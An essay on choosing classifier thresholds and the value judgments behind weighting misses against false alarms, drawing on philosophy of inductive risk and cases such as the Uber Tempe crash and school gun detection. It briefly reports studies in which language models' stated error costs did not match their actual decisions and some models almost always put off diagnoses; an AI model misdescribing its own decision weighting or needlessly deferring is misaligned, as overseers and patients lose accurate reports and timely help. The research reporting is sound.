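If the threshold is chosen to maximise F1, the weight of a miss relative to a false alarm depends on how good the classifier is. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that, for calibrated scores, this threshold is half of the best F1 the classifier can reach. If the camera system's best F1 is B's 0.52, the threshold is 0.26, which implies that a miss is about 2.8 times as bad as a false alarm. A better classifier with a best F1 of 0.9 has a threshold of 0.45 and a ratio of about 1.2. Improving the model therefore makes each miss count for less relative to a false alarm, even though the consequences of each error for the people on camera are the same. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, the threshold can never be above 0.5, so F1 is unsuitable for anyone who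 thinks false alarms are worse than misses.

The F1 threshold also depends on which other cases are in the batch. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, the system flags a case with a probability of 0.1 if every other case in its batch scores lower. In a large batch where all the others score 0.5, the threshold rises to about a third and the system does not flag the same case. A classifier that has learned nothing and gives every case the same score gets its best F1 by flagging every case.

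Developers also use such measures to choose between models. In *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?*, Dyrland and colleagues (2022) invent a medical example with two types of tumour. Patients with one type live 500 months if doctors identify it correctly and die at once if they don't. Patients with the other type live 350 months if doctors get it right and 300 if they get it wrong. A classifier with 75 percent accuracy beats one with 62 percent accuracy on F1 and most other common measures. Yet patients would live seven months longer on average with the less accurate classifier, because it makes fewer fatal mistakes.

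Dyrland and colleagues conclude that a performance measure should multiply the share of cases with each outcome by a fixed value for that outcome and add up the results. Net benefit, which doctors use to compare prediction models, has this form. F1 does not, and neither does the area under the ROC curve, a popular summary of performance across all thresholds. Flores and colleagues explain that this area averages over many cost ratios and that the model's own scores determine how much each ratio counts. Dyrland and colleagues also find that a measure of the form they recommend ranks more pairs of classifiers correctly than F1 or the area under the curve does, even when the values it uses have errors as large as 20 percent of the highest value.

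Another approach, named after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, avoids cost ratios by setting a limit on one kind of error and then making the other as rare as possible. In *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), they ask whether it is worse to convict an innocent man or acquit a guilty one, and answer that it depends on the consequences, including whether the punishment is death or a fine. They say that they can show mathematically how to control the two risks, but that how to strike the balance "must be left to the investigator". Rudner made much the same point 20 years later.

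Teachers who use detectors of AI-written essays mainly want to avoid accusing honest students, so *DACTYL* (2025) sets a maximum false positive rate and uses the threshold that comes closest to it without exceeding it. This rule is easy to explain, and nobody has to decide how many missed cheats equal one false accusation. But the ratio implied by the limit still depends on the base rate. Suppose the camera operators allow a false positive rate of up to 10 percent and therefore choose A over B. At a base rate of 1 percent, this choice implies a ratio of at least 45. If half of all cases showed a person, the minimum would be only 0.45, because moving from B to A would catch 1,000 more people for 450 more false alarms. A low limit can also seem safer than it is, since most of B's flags are false alarms despite its low false positive rate. *DACTYL* also considers setting the threshold by the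 share of flags that are correct, which addresses this problem directly.

### When a threshold does not reveal a weighting

The formula applies only to calibrated scores. Version 5 of MegaDetector needed different thresholds from version 4, although the update did not change biologists' priorities, so the software's default threshold of 0.2 can't be taken to mean that a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm. The same problem affects similarity scores, such as those from police face-matching software. A similarity of 0.9 measures how alike two photographs are, but the chance that they show the same person also depends on who is in the database.

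Language models are often poorly calibrated too. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely patients in written case descriptions were to need emergency care. The models were good at ranking patients by risk, but most gave poorly calibrated probabilities. Two hospitals with the same priorities might therefore need different thresholds if they used different models. The researchers suggest that each hospital state its cost ratio, have clinicians review a modest sample of local cases, and find the threshold with the lowest total cost on that sample. Like the comparison of A and B, this method relies on counts of errors, so it doesn't require calibrated scores.

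Limited capacity can also decide the threshold. At A the camera system flags 1,080 cases, and at B it flags 169. If the guards have time to check only 200, they must choose B, even if they think a missed person is 500 times as bad as a false alarm. Flores and colleagues give the example of intensive care beds. When a hospital has a fixed number of beds, admitting one patient can mean refusing another, so the threshold depends on who else is ill that week. The number of beds or guards may reflect a judgment about how bad missed cases are, but the people who made that judgment were probably setting a budget and may never have seen the classifier.

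A third option, such as sending a case to a human reviewer, replaces the single threshold with two. Suppose a miss costs 9, a false alarm costs 1, and a review costs 0.3 and always gets the right answer. The system should then dismiss cases below 0.033, flag cases above 0.7 and send everything in between to the reviewer. Under the single-threshold formula, 0.7 would imply that a miss is less than half as bad as a false alarm, and 0.033 would imply that it is 29 times as bad. An observer must also know the cost of review to recover the true ratio of 9. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) include this cost in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* when they infer weightings from language models' medical decisions. They could hardly have made sense of the results without it, since several models almost always put off the diagnosis when given a plain prompt.

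Costs may also differ from case to case. In Elkan's example of credit card fraud, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the whole amount, while refusing a genuine one costs $20 in customer annoyance plus the lost 2 percent fee. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20, because it may prevent further fraud. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment if the chance of fraud is above 40 percent, but a $1,000 payment if it is above 4 percent. If the bank used one threshold for all payments, the cost ratio implied by that threshold would be wrong for most of them.

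Some people will object to putting numbers on the costs of errors at all, which Feng and colleagues say is sometimes "difficult or immoral". A judge who demands strong evidence before sending anyone to prison may believe that innocent people have a right not to be there, and that preventing more crimes cannot make up for violating it. That judge need not think a wrongful conviction is exactly ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. A limit on false positives suits this view better than a cost ratio, but imperfectly, because any limit above zero still lets the system flag some innocent people, and whoever chose it could have made it stricter by letting more guilty people go. An outsider can calculate a ratio from that choice. The ratio is useful because it shows how many more guilty people go free for each innocent person protected, but it doesn't show how much the judge thinks the right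 is worth.

### Implied and intended weightings

Smits points out that any threshold in use is the best one for some cost ratio, but doubts that this ratio always matches what the decision maker wants. However, a threshold inside a dent in the ROC curve is not the best choice at any ratio. An investigator needs other evidence, such as a design document or an interview, to learn what somebody intended.

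Language models often recommend actions without anyone having set a numerical threshold. In their emergency-care study, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues gave 18 model configurations 1,248 versions of patient cases. They asked for a probability and a recommendation in separate conversations, then calculated the single cost ratio that best explained each configuration's recommendations. When the prompt gave no priorities, all the ratios favoured avoiding missed emergencies, but how strongly they did so varied with the model and even with how much reasoning it did before answering. A hospital that switched to a different reasoning setting could therefore change its weighting of errors without knowing it.

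The study followed up on other researchers' finding that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, recognised only about 48 percent of clear emergencies and wrongly sent about 10 percent of other patients to the emergency department. GPT-5-mini, the model that reportedly ran the service, ranked the same patients well. When the researchers' prompt described a missed emergency as five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the share of emergencies caught rose by roughly 50 percent. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues conclude that much of the problem lay in how the model weighted the two errors, not in its medical knowledge.

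However, weighting cannot be the whole explanation, because unnecessary referrals did not increase, and changing only the threshold normally reduces one kind of error while increasing the other. The researchers acknowledge that the service caught fewer emergencies than the model's probabilities should have allowed at the same false alarm rate. They suggest that it may not have followed any single cost ratio. It is also unclear whether anyone intended to favour fewer referrals, since the service's instructions are not public.

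Asking a model how it weighs errors doesn't reliably reveal the weighting it uses, either. Yamin, Tang and colleagues asked models which error costs they would use, then compared the answers with the models' decisions. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the stated costs matched 24 percent of its decisions, while costs inferred from its behaviour matched 82 percent. The gap was much smaller for Llama 4 Scout, with matches of 55 and 61 percent.

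Users can state their own ratio in the prompt, but models vary in how well they follow it. In the emergency-care study, GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering followed the requested ratios closely over most of the range, while two Claude models moved in the right direction but not far enough. Smaller, older models do worse. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on diabetes cases, using 11 cost ratios and three wordings of each. Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording produced decisions that shifted in opposite directions as misses or false alarms became more costly and also followed the correct order of the ratios.

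If nobody supplies the costs, the formula cannot produce a threshold. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues included this situation when they trained small language models. In some versions of the dropout case, they replaced the cost of unnecessary support with the irrelevant detail that the support takes about 45 minutes. The correct response was then to report the probability of dropping out, name the missing cost and make no decision.

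## Whether reporting only probabilities removes the value judgment

Three years after Rudner's paper, Richard Jeffrey agreed in *Valuation and acceptance of scientific hypotheses* that anyone who accepts or rejects a hypothesis has to weigh the harm of a mistake. He concluded that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses, and should only report probabilities for other people to act on.

If the same division of labour worked for AI systems, developers could build a classifier without judging which mistakes matter more. Critics reply that developers make these judgments long before anyone sets a threshold.

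### One vaccine for a child and a monkey

In Jeffrey's example, technicians test a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and find no active virus, which makes it probable that the whole batch is safe. But the hypothesis "this vaccine is free from active polio virus" doesn't specify who will receive it. A doctor may want to inoculate a child, and a vet may want to inoculate a pet monkey. The evidence could be good enough for the monkey but not for the child.

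Suppose the tests leave a 0.1 percent chance that the batch contains active virus. The vet thinks infecting a monkey would be 100 times as bad as wasting a good batch, so by the threshold formula the vet should refuse the batch only if the chance is above about 1 percent. The doctor puts the ratio at 10,000 for a child, which lowers the limit to about 0.01 percent. The vet should therefore use the batch, and the doctor should refuse it. A scientist who declares the batch either safe or unsafe gives one of them the wrong answer. Always using the strictest standard doesn't solve this, because it is too strict for everyone with less at stake. If the scientist reports the 0.1 percent chance instead, the vet and the doctor can each apply their own limit.

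Jeffrey thought the problem was even worse for scientific laws, which people use in so many different decisions that there is no single answer to how bad a mistake would be. But he was not fully satisfied with his own proposal. It requires a good theory of how evidence determines a probability, and it looks nothing like ordinary science. Physics textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws, without giving their probabilities.

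In the machine-learning version of this proposal, developers supply scores and users choose thresholds, as they already do with MegaDetector. A mountain rescue team and a biologist counting hikers could run the same model at different thresholds, and the developers would not need to know about either use. Choosing a threshold still requires a value judgment, but the person who will act on the result makes it, as Jeffrey wanted.

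Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, offers a broader version of this defence. He argues that scientists can systematically avoid value-laden decisions by making their uncertainties explicit and wording their findings carefully. They can hedge a finding without giving a probability, for example by stating a range. Betz takes as his model the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. A reply, *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, objects that even the IPCC has to "translate" claims. Developers have a comparable problem when a score of 0.3 has to appear on a guard's screen as either "possible person" or "probably nothing".

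### Rudner's reply

Rudner argued in 1953 that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted another hypothesis, namely that p is the right figure. The evidence for this hypothesis is also incomplete, so the scientist must again decide whether the evidence is strong enough.

Jeffrey answered that it is not a scientist's job to accept any hypotheses, including hypotheses about probabilities. But he counted Rudner's point among the most serious difficulties for his view, and admitted that these difficulties might be fatal to it. Even if they were, he thought the idea that scientists accept hypotheses would still be untenable.

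*Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference* (MacGillivray, 2019) gives a more technical answer to a modern form of the objection, that people can be uncertain about their probabilities. It argues that this uncertainty reduces to a single probability. If an analyst thinks the chance of flooding is equally likely to be 10 or 30 percent, the probability to use for the decision at hand is 20 percent. The analyst can also report how much the figure might move when new data arrive. This seems right, but the analyst still had to settle on 10, 30 and "equally likely". Rudner and Jeffrey disagreed about whether that step involves weighing harms or only honestly reporting what the analyst believes.

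A developer accepts a claim when releasing a classifier and telling users that they can read a score of 0.3 as a 30 percent chance, although calculating the score itself involves no such acceptance. The claim rests on a limited number of test cases, and it is reasonable to demand more of them for a hospital than for a wildlife survey. Rudner's reply therefore applies to the decision to release a model. It only slightly weakens Jeffrey's proposal, because the developer can publish the test results and users can repeat the test on their own cases.

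### Douglas's reply and the rat liver slides

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, looks at the steps scientists take before they arrive at a probability. They choose a method, turn their observations into data, and interpret the data. They can make a mistake at each step, and the officials who receive the final result may never learn that the scientists made a choice.

Her main case is a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, that Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. They gave rats dioxin for two years, close to a rat's natural lifespan, and then examined their organs for tumours. The livers of the female rats became especially important to regulators. The study had 50 female rats at each of three doses and a control group that received none. Pathologists looked at slides of liver tissue and judged whether each rat had a tumour.

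Another pathologist, Robert Squire, reread the slides in 1980 at the request of the US Environmental Protection Agency, and a team of seven pathologists reread them in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The three readings gave different tumour counts from the same slides.

Specialists had revised the categories for abnormal rat livers in the mid-1980s to make them clearer. The seven pathologists used the new categories and still disagreed, so they voted, and four votes out of seven decided the result. The article about their work called this a consensus, but Douglas points out that it was a simple majority. The new reading led Maine to relax its dioxin regulation.

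Douglas argues that pathologists deciding how to treat doubtful slides have to consider the consequences they can foresee. If they call every doubtful slide harmless, they will miss some tumours, so dioxin will look safer than it is and the public may be exposed to too much of it. Calling them all tumours will raise some false alarms, and companies may have to pay for needless regulation.

Hiding which rats received dioxin solves the problem only if doubtful slides are equally common among dosed and control rats. A pathologist who tends to see tumours would then see too many in both groups, and the difference between the groups would be roughly right. But most of the doubtful growths were in livers from the two higher doses. Those livers also showed visible signs of poisoning, so an experienced pathologist could recognise them. Suppose that 10 of 50 high-dose slides are doubtful and none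 of the control slides are (these figures are invented). Counting the doubtful slides as tumours then adds 20 percentage points to the apparent effect of dioxin, even if the pathologist doesn't know which slide is which.

The counts could also be interpreted in different ways. The lowest dose did not produce a statistically significant increase in tumours, which could mean that small doses are safe. But with only 50 rats per dose, the study could not have detected one extra cancer per 100 animals. Countries that assumed a safe dose exists set limits about 100 times higher than countries that did not, such as the United States.

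The case shows that experts had to use their judgment and that regulation depended on the result. It doesn't show that Dow, the agency or the paper industry influenced what anyone saw, and Douglas's argument doesn't depend on such influence. Jeffrey could reply that the pathologists should have given each slide a probability instead of a yes or a no. That would have kept information that was lost in the vote, although they would still have needed to agree on what counts as a tumour.

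### From liver slides to training labels

Developers of classifiers face the pathologists' problem when they prepare training data, because they first have to define the category. A labelling guide for "person" has to say whether to include a cyclist, a driver behind a windscreen or a face on a billboard. If the guide puts cyclists under "vehicle", a model that has learned it well will give cyclists a low score for "person", and those scores can be perfectly calibrated by the guide's standard. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) make a similar point in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* about benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. At best, a benchmark score measures performance on one dataset and one learning problem, which includes a definition of what the model should predict.

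The developers must also decide what to do when labellers disagree. Suppose three people label 80 difficult images, 40 of dim shapes among trees and 40 of distant figures on a ridge.

| | Dim shapes | Distant figures |
|---|---|---|
| All three labellers see a person | 4 | 20 |
| Two do | 6 | 0 |
| One does | 20 | 0 |
| None does | 10 | 20 |
| Positive if any of three sees a person | 30 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
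| Positive if a majority of three does | 10 of 40 | 20 of 40 |

The "any" rule produces 50 positive labels and the majority rule produces 30 from the same images and votes. Suppose the model can distinguish dim shapes from distant figures but cannot distinguish the images within each group. If it learns its labels well, it will assign each image a probability equal to the share of positive labels in its group. Switching from the "any" rule to the majority rule then lowers the probability for dim shapes from 0.75 to 0.25 and leaves the probability for distant figures at 0.5.

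Both models are perfectly calibrated against their own labels, but they rank the two groups in opposite orders. A user who wants alerts for dim shapes but not for distant figures can set a threshold of 0.6 on the first model. No threshold on the second model will do this, because any threshold low enough to flag the dim shapes also flags the distant figures.

A developer who worries mainly about overlooking people has a reason to use the "any" rule, while one who worries mainly about false alarms has a reason to require a majority or all three votes. The pathologists made a similar choice when they required four votes. If they had counted a tumour whenever at least one of the seven saw it, their total would have been the same or higher.

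Developers also have to choose which cases to collect. In *Values in Machine Learning*, Sterkenburg discusses an early neural network that read handwritten digits. Its developers trained it on postcodes from mail that passed through Buffalo, New York, and found it made mistakes on writing styles missing from its training data. Adding more styles would have taken time and money, so someone had to judge when the collection was representative enough. Sterkenburg thinks such judgments inevitably involve more than the search for truth.

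### Karaca's reply

Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, argues that the model itself can reflect how bad different errors are. Training algorithms are designed to minimise the loss, a total penalty for wrong outputs on the training examples. Developers can make the penalty larger for one kind of error than for the other.

Karaca gives the example of a bank predicting which loan applicants are low-risk. A bank keen to take risks will penalise the model heavily for rejecting good customers, while a cautious bank will penalise it more for accepting bad ones. Trained on the same past loans, the two models end up with different weights and so give different scores. Karaca concludes that developers have to make social value judgments while building such a model, which conflicts with Jeffrey's wish to keep these judgments out of scientific method.

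But users can sometimes reverse the effect. Suppose the developers use log loss, a standard loss for training models to output probabilities, and multiply the penalty on positive cases by w. If the model is flexible enough and has plenty of data, a case with a true probability p will get the score

s = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

With w = 9, a case with a 10 percent probability gets a score of 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 on these scores therefore leads to the same decisions as a threshold of 0.1 on ordinary probabilities. A user who knows w can recover the probability from p = s / (s + w(1 − s)). Even a user who doesn't know w can try different thresholds on labelled cases, because the weighting leaves all cases in the same order. (Elkan's result about deleting negative examples follows the same formula, with w = 99.)

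Real models have limits and may have to do worse on some cases to do better on others, so changing the penalties can change what the model learns. In an extreme example, a camera system can use only one cue, either heat or shape. It is trained on 100 images, 10 of which show a person.

| | Heat | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| People caught, of 10 | 10 | 6 |
| False alarms, of 90 | 30 | 2 |
| Penalty if all errors count as 1 | 30 | 6 |
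| Penalty if a miss counts as 9 | 30 | 38 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 94% |
| Balanced accuracy | 83% | 79% |
| F1 score | 0.40 | 0.67 |

Training with equal penalties selects the shape model. If a miss counts as much as nine false alarms, training selects the heat model instead. A rescue team that receives the shape model can't turn it into the heat model by lowering the threshold. The shape model gives the four people it misses the same score as 88 images without a person, so a threshold low enough to catch them flags all 100 images. Modern neural networks combine many cues, so the effect should usually be much smaller, but users can't assume it is zero.

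The last rows of the table show the same problem in choosing between finished models. Developers usually train several candidates and release the one that does best on some measure. Here, shape does best on accuracy and F1, but heat does best on balanced accuracy. In *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction*, Ratti lists performance measures, parameter settings and small technical decisions about preparing data among the choices that narrow down which model emerges.

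Karaca agrees that the choice of model depends on users' values, but he describes the reasons for preferring F1 when positive cases are rare as purely epistemic, meaning they concern only the search for truth. That is hard to accept because F1 weights misses against false alarms in its own way, as Lipton and colleagues' threshold result implies. Someone who prefers F1 because it ignores the many easy negative cases still adopts that weighting.

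### How far the replies go

The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson comes close to arguing that every decision in machine learning is a value judgment. Training data always fit many models that disagree about new cases, a problem known as underdetermination. Developers therefore need further assumptions to choose between the models, and Johnson doubts that anyone can cleanly separate the factual assumptions from the social ones.

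Sterkenburg thinks this argument reaches its conclusion too quickly. The developers of the digit reader assumed that if a detector for a visual feature is useful in one part of an image, it is probably useful in other parts too. They built this belief about images into the network to make it more accurate, and did not need a social preference to make that choice. Other choices, such as the exact formula for the loss, had more to do with mathematical convenience. Sterkenburg accepts that such choices are inevitable, but leaves open whether convenience belongs with moral and social values.

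Sterkenburg's criticism protects Jeffrey's proposal less than it might seem to. He concentrates on how an algorithm learns from data and largely sets aside how bad different errors are. For most of his argument, he treats the choice of loss as part of stating the problem, before learning starts, although he grants that the two stages are hard to separate in real systems. The rule for merging votes and the penalty for a miss mostly belong to stating the problem, so someone could agree with everything he says about the digit reader and still think that these two choices depend on which mistakes are worse.

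MacGillivray defends Jeffrey's side more directly. He accepts that values influence which risks people study and which policies they consider, but he doesn't want them to affect how analysts weigh evidence. He says analysts who are unsure about a choice should try several options and report how the results change. Values then enter openly in a decision analysis, which lists the possible actions and says how good or bad each outcome would be. One of his reasons resembles the vaccine example. The consequences of overestimating a flood risk depend on whether the government responds by moving people out of their homes or by improving evacuation plans, and the analyst may not know which it will do.

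This is good advice for the dioxin case. Regulators who saw all three readings of the slides could judge for themselves how much depended on the doubtful ones. A developer could likewise train one model on the "any" labels and another on the majority labels, and offer both. But three options each for the category, the voting rule, the cases, the loss and the metric would give 243 possible versions, and training even one large model can be expensive. MacGillivray sensibly recommends matching the effort to the scale of the problem, but nobody can judge that scale without some idea of how bad the mistakes would be, so values still affect which alternatives the developer leaves out.

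Reporting a range of probabilities is easier. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) describes methods from economics for calculating the bounds that data and credible assumptions allow, so that people can make decisions without first accepting one theory. In the labelling example, suppose everyone agrees that a person is present when all three labellers see one, and absent when none does. Then between 10 and 75 percent of the dim shapes are people. A rescue team with a threshold of 0.05 should investigate them all, and a biologist with a threshold of 0.9 should ignore them, whichever labellers were right.

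A user with a threshold of 0.3 cannot decide from the range alone and needs a further rule, such as choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Jeffrey considered a rule of this kind and found it too pessimistic as a general policy, though he thought it might suit some decisions. Whichever rule the user adopts, the decision remains theirs, as Jeffrey wanted.

### What moving the threshold can undo

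If a developer's choice changed the scores but not the order of the cases, a user can undo it by moving the threshold. Examples are the penalty w in a very flexible model and a model whose scores are all too high. To do this, the user needs either the conversion formula or enough labelled cases to find the right threshold by trial and error.

A new threshold can't reverse the order of two cases or separate cases with the same score. If the labelling guide counted cyclists as vehicles, a carmaker could lower the threshold for "person" until the system detected most cyclists, but the system would also flag everything else with an equally low score. The carmaker might do better by making the car brake for vehicles as well as people in the same position. Even that might not work if the developers had left cyclists out of the training data.

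Users can at least check what they have been given by collecting some cases of their own, labeling them by their own definition and counting the errors at each threshold. Karaca grants that once the test cases and their labels are fixed, measuring how well a model fits them involves no social values, and he notes that this agrees with Jeffrey. Freiesleben and Zezulka say the results will hold for future cases if the test data are independent of the model, are sampled independently from the same source as the future cases, and include enough cases.

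If the car either fails to detect too many cyclists or brakes constantly at every threshold the carmaker tests, the carmaker needs another model or new training. New labels may take little work to produce if the developers kept the original images and each labeller's votes, because the carmaker can merge the votes by a different rule. If they kept only the final yes or no for each image, someone has to look at the images again, as the pathologists did with the slides.

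## Detecting people on the road and weapons in schools

Even a well-trained model is only one part of the system that operates a car's brakes. The system receives a stream of pictures and has to decide many times a second whether to react, whereas a wildlife camera can treat each picture separately. The car's designers therefore choose several cut-offs, waiting times and rules, each of which can reduce misses but add false alarms, or the reverse.

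### From candidate boxes to braking

An object detector draws boxes around possible objects, gives each box a score for every category, such as 0.6 for "person" and 0.2 for "cyclist", and discards boxes that score below a cut-off. Several of the remaining boxes often surround the same object, so the software keeps the one with the highest score and deletes any that overlap it by more than a set amount. The detector can count two people walking side by side as one if designers set that amount too low, or one person as two if they set it too high.

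A tracker then links the detections from frame to frame, which lets the software estimate how fast an object is moving and in what direction. Designers may have the system ignore an object until it has appeared in several frames, because a reflection can look like a person for a moment. Suppose that, at a given cut-off, the detector finds a real pedestrian in 80 percent of frames and reports a pedestrian at an empty spot in 5 percent (these figures are invented). If errors in different frames are independent, three frames give these results:

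| Frames in which the object must appear | Pedestrians missed | False alarms at an empty spot |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of three | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| At least two of three | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| All three | 48.8% | 0.01% |

The same low score cut-off applies in every row, yet a system that required a detection in all three frames would miss almost half the people. An outsider therefore couldn't tell from the cut-off alone how worried the designers were about missing people. Waiting for more frames removes fewer false alarms than the table suggests, because real errors are not independent. For example, a bush shaped like a person looks like one in every frame. The car also keeps moving while the system waits, and at 45 mph (20 metres a second) it travels about two metres per extra frame if the camera takes ten a second.

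The software next predicts where the object is going. If it predicts that a pedestrian will stay on the pavement, the car won't brake, however high the score for "person". The designers also have to decide how hard the car may brake and whether a human should step in first. A school security system has similar stages, but it ends with an alert instead of braking.

The threshold formula applies to a single decision, so an investigator can't infer the weighting from the threshold alone in a chain of decisions like this one. They would have to compare the whole system's error counts under different settings, as with thresholds A and B.

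### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental driving system. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the system's records.

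| Seconds before impact | Classification | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Detected her by radar, with no predicted path into the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Treated her as stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown, alternating | Switched between "stationary" and "travelling along the next lane" |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Treated her as stationary, then as travelling along the next lane |
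| 1.5 | Unknown object | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Recognised an emergency and began a one-second pause |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Ended the pause, sounded an alert and began a plan to slow gradually |

The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but the software did not correctly predict her path. Whenever her classification changed, it stopped using her earlier positions in its predictions. It treated unknown objects as stationary and generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lanes. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and the NTSB found that the design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

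Uber called the one-second pause "action suppression". It applied when avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than a set limit. During the pause the system held back braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. Uber told investigators it feared that false alarms could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason. Needless hard braking can cause rear-end collisions. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not attribute these to needless braking.

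The pause took up one of the last 1.2 seconds. Another rule then kept the car from braking hard, because the system would not use the maximum permitted braking to make a collision less severe if it could not prevent it. At 43 mph the car needed about 27 metres to stop at the permitted limit, and the recorded speeds imply that it had about 22 when the emergency began. Braking at that limit from then on would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 17 mph. The actual speed would have been higher, because brakes take time to reach full force and Uber's system also limited how quickly they could do so. But a slower impact is less likely to kill, and the rule gave no weight to this.

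Both rules relied on the operator. An attentive driver can brake during a one-second pause, so the pause should add little risk when someone is watching the road. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact. This operator was streaming a television show on a phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes and did not look up until about a second before the crash. The system did not alert her when the pause began. Less than five months earlier, Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, Fortune (2019) reported. That decision made it more dangerous for the same software to miss a pedestrian.

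The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies thought that the two systems' radars could interfere and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, avoided her in 17 of them, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and doesn't show how often the system would brake for nothing, so it can't settle whether Volvo had struck a better balance between missed hazards and false alarms. It does show that braking could have helped at about the time Uber's system began to wait.

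After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when the classification changes and to brake as hard as permitted even when a collision is unavoidable. It also put a second operator back in the car. Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. If that is right, most of the lost time came from poor tracking and prediction, and only one second from the pause. Better tracking can reduce misses without adding needless braking, just as a better model has a higher ROC curve. Removing the pause would have saved time but caused more false alarms.

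### The US rule on automatic braking

Many cars with human drivers can also brake automatically for pedestrians. In May 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopted Standard No. 127, which requires new light vehicles to have automatic emergency braking. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), published in the Federal Register, requires the system to brake for an imminent collision with a pedestrian at any speed between 10 and 73 km/h (about 6 to 45 mph), and with a vehicle ahead at up to 145 km/h. In track tests, the car must not touch the dummy pedestrian or vehicle.

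The standard also includes two false activation tests, which check that the car doesn't brake hard unnecessarily. In one, the car drives over a steel plate in the road, and in the other it passes between two parked cars.

The standard therefore permits no misses in its collision tests but sets no overall limit on how often a car may brake needlessly on real roads. A car could pass both false activation tests and still brake for shadows under a bridge. This is a little like the Neyman–Pearson approach of limiting one kind of error first, although "no misses" applies only to the situations on the test track. The imbalance may be reasonable, because drivers notice needless braking and complain, which already gives carmakers a motive to prevent it, whereas few buyers can test whether a car would stop for a child.

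Carmakers originally had until 1 September 2029 to comply. NHTSA amended the standard in November 2024 after several petitions, then delayed the amendments' effective date (NHTSA, 2025). Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, reported that by April 2026 further regulatory action, a lawsuit and a freeze by the Trump administration had left carmakers unsure whether, when and in what form the standard would take effect.

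### A missed gun and a crisp packet

Omnilert, a Virginia company, sells software that searches footage from existing security cameras for visible guns. More than 600 schools use it, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026). Two incidents in 2025 drew attention to opposite mistakes. The system failed to report a gun in one and issued an alert about a student who had no gun in the other.

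On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, fired ten shots in the cafeteria within 17 seconds. He killed a 16-year-old student, wounded another and then killed himself. Omnilert was running at the school but sent no alert about his gun, so human reviewers had nothing to check.

Amanda Musa of CNN reported that district officials blamed the miss on the shooter's distance from the cameras, while Omnilert's chief executive said the gun was not visible. A lower threshold might catch a distant gun with a low score, but no threshold can catch a gun that does not appear in the picture. Gizmodo reported that the system did detect the guns of police officers who arrived later, which suggests that it could recognise a gun when a camera had a clear view.

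Omnilert later told Undark that nobody had brandished the gun in view of cameras "running visual gun detection". It has since recommended that schools turn on detection for every suitable camera where feasible. The number of cameras running detection is another setting that affects misses, and adding cameras creates more chances for false alarms. The school had no metal detectors, which critics of its security say would probably have found the gun. Frank Landymore of the technology site Futurism reported that a student wounded by the shooter had sued Omnilert and the company that installed the system.

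The other incident happened on 20 October 2025 at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Taki Allen, a student, was sitting outside with friends after football practice and had just finished a bag of Doritos. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

- 7:04 p.m.: Omnilert sent an alert.
- 7:05 to 7:06 p.m.: Two school safety officials and a facilitator from the county police reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
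- 7:17 p.m.: The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours.
- 7:23 p.m.: The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

Allen told The Baltimore Banner that officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. They found only the crisp packet.

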